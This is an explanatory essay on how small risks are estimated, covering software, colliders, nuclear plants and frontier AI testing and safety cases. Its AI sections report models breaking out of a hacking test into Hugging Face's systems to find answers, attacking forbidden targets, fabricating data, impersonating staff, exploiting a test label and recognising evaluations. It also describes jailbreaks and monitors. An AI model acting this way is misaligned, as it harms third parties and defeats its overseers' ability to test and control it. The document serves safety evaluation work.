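Suppose that program passes 1,000 tests. The worst fault it could still contain would cause about one failure in 1,400 uses, which is rare enough to have escaped the tests by luck but common enough to appear soon. Even allowing for such a fault, the chance that the program survives its next 1,000 uses is at least 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the observer with no opinion. For the next million uses, the guaranteed minimum is only just over 90 per cent. The 1,000 tests contribute less than a tenth of a percentage point of that, and the rest comes from the starting belief.

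*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this reasoning to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software at all. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights, but test pilots might make only 1,000 before approval. The paper argues that the regulator needs enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. The same approach would suit many new technologies if an early failure does limited harm. It offers much less protection if the first failure could be a global catastrophe.

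CBI cannot supply the 90 per cent, so it must come from another source. The method is also cautious only about the question the engineer asks. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most pessimistic belief for one question may not be the most pessimistic for another.

The tests may also be less informative than they seem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider failures that come in clusters, for example because a program mishandles a long run of similar inputs. A series of tests that misses those inputs won't reveal the problem. In the extreme case, where every test must have the same outcome as the first, a million passed tests provide no more evidence than one. They found that assuming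 tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

Poor records cause a similar problem. A driverless car's safety monitor can brake when it should not or fail to brake when it should, and a log may record only that it made an error, not which kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Evidence from one place may also be less informative about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving less weight to a car's clean record when it moves to new surroundings.

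### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Where testing is impossible, a small probability rests entirely on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance given that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

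P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In their example, the report's figure, P(X|A), is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so they give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also suppose that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

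Error rates in research and medicine help test whether one in 1,000 is a fair estimate of the chance of a flaw. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model put the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, despite having strong reasons to be careful. These comparisons are rough, and many flaws would not change a safety report's conclusion, while some would make it too pessimistic. Still, the comparisons make it hard to believe that a long and novel argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious mistake.

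The mistake may be in the arithmetic, the model of the particular situation, or the underlying theory. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its underlying theory. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies heat, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

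Ord and colleagues consider several objections. One is that a flaw could equally mean that the report overstated the danger. They reply that when the estimate is already close to zero, the truth has far more room to lie above it than below. Another is that if every argument might be flawed, people could never safely do anything, even drop a pencil. But nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also consider that their own method might be wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is and the report's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two answers is about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure.

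The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. It is roughly the probability a well-informed person would assign if the report had never existed. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only two in a billion, and the possible flaw would hardly matter. Their formula is therefore more useful for showing when a reported probability is too small to take literally than for producing a better one.

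Their main remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. But arguments can share flaws. If a tenth of each argument's possible flaws would also defeat the other, the probability of catastrophe is about one in ten million, so the second argument reduces the risk only tenfold. A second argument based on different evidence therefore helps much more than another version of the first.

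### Three cases from physics

Physicists designing the first atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether the reaction might then spread through the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from August 1946, a year after the first explosions. They compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. Even when they assumed deliberately high reaction rates, the losses exceeded the gains, so the reaction would die out.

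"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gave no probability, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. This was a fair description, since the argument rested almost entirely on theory. In 1954, a Los Alamos model of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb left out an important contribution from one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The calculation about burning air involved different physics and may have had a much larger margin of safety, but it could also have left out something important.

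Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider raised a different fear. Some theories allow for "strange matter", which contains a type of quark missing from ordinary atoms. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, and a collision produced a small, negatively charged clump of it, the clump might convert the whole planet into strange matter.

The most natural reassurance is that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider reaches, without destroying it. This argument does not depend on knowing whether strange matter exists. But a cosmic ray hits something nearly stationary, so whatever it creates flies off at great speed and might pass through the Moon harmlessly. Two collider beams that meet head-on could leave a clump of strange matter almost at rest, giving it more time to react with the matter around it.

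Dar, De Rújula and Heinz addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If those collisions produced slow clumps, the clumps would end up in new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated a chance of disaster below two in a billion for each year the collider ran. The argument starts from observation, but Ord and colleagues note that it takes about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

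Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised both this paper and Brookhaven's own report in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). He found mistakes in how different versions stated the probabilities, and he objected to treating such bounds as sufficient. A bound of two in a billion a year is one in 50 million over ten years, which allows for 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Brookhaven's most cautious bound allowed for 60,000. The laboratory's reviewers had at first suggested that the astronomical bounds were reassuring enough on their own, but their revised report relied on theoretical arguments that dangerous clumps were impossible.

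A subtler flaw remained until 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. This was lower than the original bound, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a greater risk. But experts had missed the flaw, and the new figure depends on a model of planet formation.

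The main worry about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a study of how courts might assess such experiments, describes how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. In its 2003 review, CERN answered that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

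In the resulting 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that would have stopped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, some would grow too slowly to matter, and any that grew quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers still observe.

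| Argument for safety | What it mainly rests on | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Burning air loses heat faster than it produces it | Theory | The model leaves out a reaction |
| Black holes evaporate | Theory | Hawking radiation does not occur |
| Cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon | Observation | Collider products move more slowly |
| Dense stars have survived cosmic rays | Observation, with a theory of how stars trap black holes | The stars would not trap or feed them as expected |

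The evaporation and charge arguments both use quantum theory near a black hole, so one mistake could undermine both. The survival of the stars is a more independent check and the best reason to trust the overall conclusion. Ord and colleagues praised the layered approach but wanted more analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a number that low. Many physicists would probably put the chance far below 0.15 per cent, because a disaster would also require several speculative ideas to be true at once, but the safety report does not include such an estimate.

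Another reason for caution is that all five members of the safety group CERN set up in 2007 worked in its own theory division. John Ellis, a leading CERN theorist, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" because reviewers could answer every new worry with the cosmic-ray argument. He may have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who is already sure of the answer is less likely to notice a gap like the one Tegmark and Bostrom found.

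### Nuclear estimates and the accident record

Nuclear power is a rare case in which small probabilities can be compared with experience. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) collects manufacturers' estimates for new reactors. The French company Areva estimated that its EPR design would suffer core damage about seven times in ten million reactor-years, and Westinghouse estimated five times for its AP1000. Officials estimated once in ten million reactor-years for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India.

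By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At Areva's rate, that much operation would produce about 0.01 core-damage accidents. Raju counted eight, including three at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami struck in 2011. The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident:

| What Raju counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, with Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 1 in 1,906 |
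| Core damage, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Large releases, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 3,049 |
| Large releases, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,082 |

Other published rates for core damage or melting range from one in 1,450 reactor-years to one in 3,704. Rose and Sweeting got the lower rate in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) by counting four core melts in 14,816 reactor-years. An earlier list by Cochran and McKinzie contains 25 cases of core damage. Raju left out experimental reactors, including the breeder on Lake Erie, where some fuel melted in 1966. He also counted Three Mile Island as a large release, although its containment kept most of the radioactivity in.

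Raju tested the manufacturers' figures with Bayesian updating, initially treating all accident rates as equally likely. Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, the resulting probability that the true rate was one in ten million or lower was about four in a trillion trillion.

That figure is itself an extremely small probability, and it depends on an argument whose assumptions include a single accident rate for every reactor in every decade. Raju reports that the conclusion still holds if safety improved greatly over time or differed between regions. The more serious difficulty is that no EPR or AP1000 was operating when he wrote, so the record comes from older reactors, including Soviet and gas-cooled designs that differ greatly from them. That record is enough to rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, an accident rate of one in ten million for the historical fleet, but not to establish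 the rate for the new designs.

The observed accident rate depends on which reactors are counted. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years, and regards Chernobyl's design as a poor guide to reactors elsewhere. American commercial plants had run for nearly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012 with one large core melt, at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 estimated one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in the American plants' operating time was a little under one in five, so their record is compatible with the estimate.

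But a narrower comparison leaves less evidence. If 100 reactors of a new design ran for 30 years without an accident, the rule of three would show only that their accident rate was below one in 1,000 per reactor-year, about 1,400 times Areva's figure. An estimate can also be far too low if it ignores common-cause failures, as Fukushima shows. Raju notes that the site had 13 backup diesel generators. The tsunami disabled 12 of them together. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

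Analysts can also compare estimates with each other before any accident occurs. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, had about ten teams estimate the reliability of the same backup water system at the Paluel nuclear plant in France. Their first estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. Discussion reduced the differences but did not eliminate them, partly because the teams had made different choices about what to include in the system and how its parts could fail. A later exercise on operators' mistakes produced even wider disagreement, sometimes between teams using the same method. A single team's error range usually reflects uncertainty about the numbers in its model, but not the possibility that another competent team would have built a different model.

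## What can red-teaming and testing before release establish?

Several teams can analyse the same design and all overlook the same flaw. Once the system exists, it can also be tested for flaws by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack or misuse it.

The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War exercises in which American officers played the Soviet side, shown in red, against their own forces, shown in blue. Computer security specialists soon adopted the idea. In the early 1970s, a US Air Force team attacked Multics, an operating system the military was considering for classified work, and broke in even though its designers had taken unusual care over security. The break-in proved that Multics had security flaws, but not how many.

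### Four ways to test an AI model

AI developers use "red-teaming" loosely for several kinds of test. Suppose a company worries that its new frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

Red-teaming could begin with an open-ended attack, in which testers look for anything harmful the model will do. Because nobody fixes the questions in advance, testers may find hazards that no analyst had listed. But two groups will try different things, so their results are hard to compare.

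A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, usually with fixed tasks such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal shows little about what the model can do.

In a safeguard test, testers try to get the same knowledge out of the version the public will use. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer wants it to refuse. They also count the harmless requests the safeguards block, because a model could be made safe by refusing everything, but then it would be useless.

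An uplift study compares people working with the model to people working without it. A model that can answer many questions about viruses may still give an amateur little help, either because the same facts are easy to find online or because the amateur's main difficulty is a lack of laboratory skill.

OpenAI published an early uplift study in January 2024. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then the company's best model. The biologists' version of GPT-4 would answer dangerous questions directly. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

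With only about 25 people in each arm, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested written answers rather than laboratory work, and GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models. Uplift studies come closest to answering the question a regulator cares about, but they take so long that a company may have a better model by the time the results arrive.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

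OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It described its tests in a system card, a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testers included:

| Tester | Time or access | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and automated attackers | Could read the model's written reasoning and the safeguards' rules | Found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking |
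| Four private red-teaming firms | A test interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | Found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Limited time, with simulated tasks | Saw the model attack forbidden targets in some runs |
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible | Saw false data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model |
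| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Versions with and without safeguards | Safeguards refused 83 per cent of harmful requests and allowed 95 per cent of harmless ones |
| Irregular, a security company | Test environments without internet access | Model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI does not report how long the private firms had for testing, which makes it harder to interpret the fact that they reported no qualifying jailbreaks. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less competent, so a firm could have found a minor one and still had nothing to report.

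The most important finding came from the capability evaluations, which led OpenAI to conclude that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, one way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Company experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

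The biology results depended more on interpretation. Astra scored 63 per cent on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's warning line of 80 per cent, which was the experts' score. But Astra had refused many questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90 per cent. Its real ability probably lies in between. OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which put Astra over the line on three of four such tests, and kept its stronger biological safeguards in place. This was the cautious choice, since OpenAI had trained the model to refuse.

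Before release, OpenAI added defences against the jailbreaks its own testers had found. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions during tool use and can pause a conversation. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more, and only vetted users can get the most sensitive help. But AISI was still running experiments to understand its own results when OpenAI released the model.

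### What a failed attack shows

A working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. Failing to find one shows only that the testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks and the four firms' did not, although the firms may have tested a version that OpenAI had already fixed. OpenAI's testers could also see more of the system and had far more computing power than most outsiders. One part of their search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip.

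As an invented example, suppose a skilled tester needs 500 hours on average to find a particular hole. If four testers spend 40 hours each, the chance that they all miss it is e^(−160/500), or about 73 per cent. After release, suppose 1,000 people spend ten hours each looking for it. Even if they are only a tenth as productive per hour as the testers, the chance that they all miss it is e^(−1,000/500), or about 14 per cent. If one person finds the hole, many others may be able to use it, because people share jailbreaks.

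Two tests of similar behaviour can also give different results, so seeing only one can leave too favourable an impression of a model, as OpenAI's test of Astra would have. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking problems with a planted, forbidden shortcut. Astra never attacked the shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55 per cent of runs. AISI gave Astra different hacking tasks, and it attacked forbidden outside targets in 12 per cent of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet and in 0.4 per cent when they ruled out internet use. AISI's tasks were entirely simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

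Large samples help only up to a point. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged no action as part of a broader plan to misbehave. By the rule of three, the true rate of such flags could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks. The result also covers only behaviour that the monitor can recognise, on tasks like those OpenAI's staff set.

Several things widen the gap between what testers find and what a model can do, and the simplest is limited testing time. A test of the browser that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded no successful attack, because the first one took 29 hours.

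Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out the model's full ability, has a similar effect. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents and saw it defeat a hardened operating system. The targets were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but someone who read only Irregular's result could have underestimated the model.

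Developers also add tools after release. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", agents that use Astra and run continuously. Testing a model on one request at a time may miss what it does when it runs continuously.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples at its two highest effort settings. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

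A successful test result needs checking before anyone treats it as proof. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks flaws memorized from the training data may have inflated the score. It then built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one biology test, a label in the software revealed how many answers were correct, and some interim versions of the model detected it. OpenAI is retiring that test.

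### Harm before release

Testing before release protects the public only if the model can do little harm before it is released. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that several of its models had left the environment for an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release check would never have applied to it.

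OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Removing safeguards makes a capability evaluation more accurate, but it also makes an escape more dangerous. OpenAI's follow-up a month later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discussed difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way out. A developer should therefore analyse the hazards of a dangerous test before running it, as a laboratory would for a dangerous experiment.

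Reports of other incidents followed the one in July. In August, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Later that month, Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI* an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, though it is unclear from that figure how many were serious.

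Independent testers can cause harm too. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three incidents in October in which AI agents probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. Another organisation was running the agents in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The agents did not reach any private data.

Harm can therefore occur during training, testing or internal use, before a model reaches any pre-release checks. In response, OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them, and at first gives only some staff access. The company also monitors all tool use by these models, including during training and tests, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. The alignment tests would catch some dangerous models before they reached employees' computers, but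 they cannot prevent harm during training or the tests themselves, when safety depends on isolating the model and stopping it quickly.

### Would better testing close the gap?

Longer and deeper access would probably help most. In the summer of 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. They could read the company's code and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen staff, and found a number of new weaknesses (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). Three days would hardly have been enough to learn how the system worked. But even this test covered the system only as it stood on the first day, and OpenAI was already changing it. Longer tests of a new model have the same problem, because testers may spend weeks on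 a version that the developer then retrains.

Independent testers have less reason than developers to want a reassuring answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using US government research centres, which take no money from AI developers, as outside assessors. They would work within the federal programme that gives officials up to 30 days' access to some models before release. The paper acknowledges that this would take more time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

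Independent testers can establish little without access, however. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer that can choose its testers can avoid those it expects to be difficult. Insiders may be better at finding weaknesses because they can see more of the system. The best arrangement would give outside testers the same access as insiders and let them publish their conclusions, except for details that would help an attacker.

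Publishing test plans in advance would make it harder for a company to adjust its standards after seeing the results. For Astra, OpenAI dropped two of its tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities and introduced three new ones. It set preliminary warning lines for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Its reasons for dropping the old tests were good, and Astra scored below the line on those as well. But the company chose the tests, set the lines and decided what the scores meant. If it had published the lines and its planned response before testing began, readers would not have to trust that it acted in good faith.

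Publishing the test questions would be a mistake, because they could end up in the next model's training data and make its scores meaningless. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. A company could publish the types of task and the warning thresholds, and show the questions only to outside assessors.

Developers already use several forms of staged release to try to limit the damage from problems that tests miss. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic later released another model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone, with strict safeguards, and the more permissive Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited number of organisations,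 but its *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days, which left little time to learn from the first stage.

A longer first stage of release would give the developer better evidence about accidents than about misuse. Vetted organisations may soon discover that a model deletes files it should leave alone. They are much less likely to spend weeks trying to make it design a weapon, so a first stage without incidents is little evidence of what criminals will manage to do later. Monitoring partly makes up for this, but OpenAI warns that its monitor can miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes. Neither staged release nor monitoring helps much once people can download the model's weights.

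## How is the evidence turned into a judgement that a system is safe enough?

Many industries use hazard lists, probabilities and test results as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before then, regulators mostly checked whether designers had followed specific rules. Critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own system might fail.

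### A safety case for an AI model

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: an objective that defines what counts as safe enough, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for that argument, and a scope that gives the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

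Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability argument", in which a developer argues that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Their sketch can be adapted to biological weapons. The top claim might be that, over the next year, a model available to anyone with a free account will give amateurs no meaningful help towards making such a weapon. "Meaningful" needs a definition too, for instance that the model does not noticeably improve the chances of an amateur who already has the internet. The developer could then divide the claim into four:

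| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer knows which steps an amateur would need help with | Hazard analysis and interviews with biologists | The analysts missed a route |
| 2. A model that scores below a set line on certain tests gives no meaningful help with those steps **(most of the doubt)** | Uplift studies and expert judgement | The tests miss some kinds of practical help |
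| 3. This model scores below the line | Capability evaluations without safeguards | The testers did not draw out its full ability |
| 4. It will stay below the line for a year | Forecasts of better prompts, tools and training, plus a margin | Someone finds a much better way to use it |

If all four supporting claims are true, the top claim follows. Most of the doubt is about the second, because it connects a test score to what a person could do in a laboratory, and there is hardly any experience to check it against. OpenAI's 2024 uplift study, for example, was small and tested only written answers. More testing of the model would strengthen the third claim but do little to support the second.

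As an invented example, suppose a reviewer is 70 per cent confident in the second claim and 95 per cent confident in each of the other three, assuming in each case that the earlier claims hold. Confidence in the whole argument is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 60 per cent. Better capability evaluations that raised confidence in the third claim to 99 per cent would raise the total to only 63 per cent. A large laboratory study of beginners working with harmless organisms might raise confidence in the second claim to 90 per cent, and the total to 77 per cent.

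A developer cannot use this argument for a model that scores above the line, as GPT-6 Astra did on three of four biology tests by OpenAI's cautious count. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer could argue instead that the model's safeguards work. The weakest step in that argument would probably be the claim that nobody will get around the safeguards. A safety case for Astra would have to explain why answers to the 17 per cent of harmful requests that got past its safeguards in SecureBio's test gave no meaningful help. A developer that wanted to release a model's weights would need a different argument, because users could remove the safeguards.

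### Nuclear safety goals

The objective in a safety case has to set an acceptable level of risk. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This threshold is specific, but by the rule of three, demonstrating it from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so a developer would have to rely on estimates.

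American nuclear regulators started setting numerical goals after Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how its expert advisory committee drafted a set in 1980. The Commission tried out a revised version for two years and adopted a final policy in 1986. The policy has two general goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives help the NRC judge whether plants meet these goals:

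- For an average person within one mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first objective allows a reactor to add a yearly risk of one in two million. If one in 500 dies of cancer each year, the second allows an added yearly risk of one in 500,000. The Commission also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

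The numerical objectives cover only deaths. An accident that caused no immediate deaths could still force a city to evacuate and ruin farmland for decades. The advisory committee recognised this in 1980, when it discussed such losses but found no defensible limit for them. The objectives also limit the risk to each person, regardless of how many people live nearby. A plant that exposes a million people to a risk of one in two million each has 1,000 times the expected deaths of a plant that exposes 1,000 people to the same risk, but both meet the first objective. The committee's draft had limited the total risk to society and given extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

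Judging whether a plant meets the objectives requires a probabilistic risk assessment, which is uncertain. In 1987 the committee advised the NRC to use the goals to judge its regulations rather than individual plants. The Commission had already said that the goals should not be the sole basis for a licensing decision, and NRC staff noted in 2000 that the policy "was not a regulation".

### As low as reasonably practicable

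British regulators rely more on the requirement that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a filter would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 for 40 years. On average it would prevent 100 × 0.00005 × 40 = 0.2 deaths. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the filter is worth £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter if it cost £1 million. Under ALARP, the operator would have to install it unless the regulator accepted that a cost of two and a half times the benefit was grossly disproportionate.

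Requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a good way to stop companies from treating a numerical limit as a target and stopping once they reach it. But ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous plant could pass if every remaining improvement were prohibitively expensive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has therefore also compared nuclear risks with everyday ones, such as traffic accidents, to decide how much risk people should have to tolerate. ALARP also requires the operator to know which improvements are available and roughly how much each would help, which AI developers often do not know.

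ALARP is especially hard to apply to global catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite. They suggest ALARP as a solution, since it lets a developer stop once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. This doesn't solve the problem, because no precaution, including never releasing the model, is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Someone would still have to decide how small a chance of extinction is acceptable.

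### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which require stronger precautions once a model has a specified capability. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic's safety framework had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction.

Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model's capabilities before release, whereas nobody can measure in advance how often criminals will misuse it. But the thresholds leave out much of what determines the risk, including how many people would try to cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and how many people would die. A model that only 50 vetted laboratories can use may cross the same threshold as one that anyone can download, although the second is far more dangerous.

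The wording also leaves room for disagreement. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies from late 2024. If a model could help a science student create a pathogen, Anthropic's policy required the company to stop developing it until stronger protections were in place, while OpenAI's barred its release but let development continue. Neither company gave a probability of harm that would justify its choice.

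### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Behrens and Özcan wrote their comparison for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They examined four industries in which accidents can harm the public:

| Industry | Who sets acceptable risk | What companies have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National regulators, guided by international standards | The plant meets the regulator's standard, such as ALARP in Britain |
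| Food | National and EU authorities, guided by an international food code | Contaminants such as pesticide residues stay below set limits |
| Medicines | National and EU authorities | The benefits to patients outweigh the harms, in trials and after sale |
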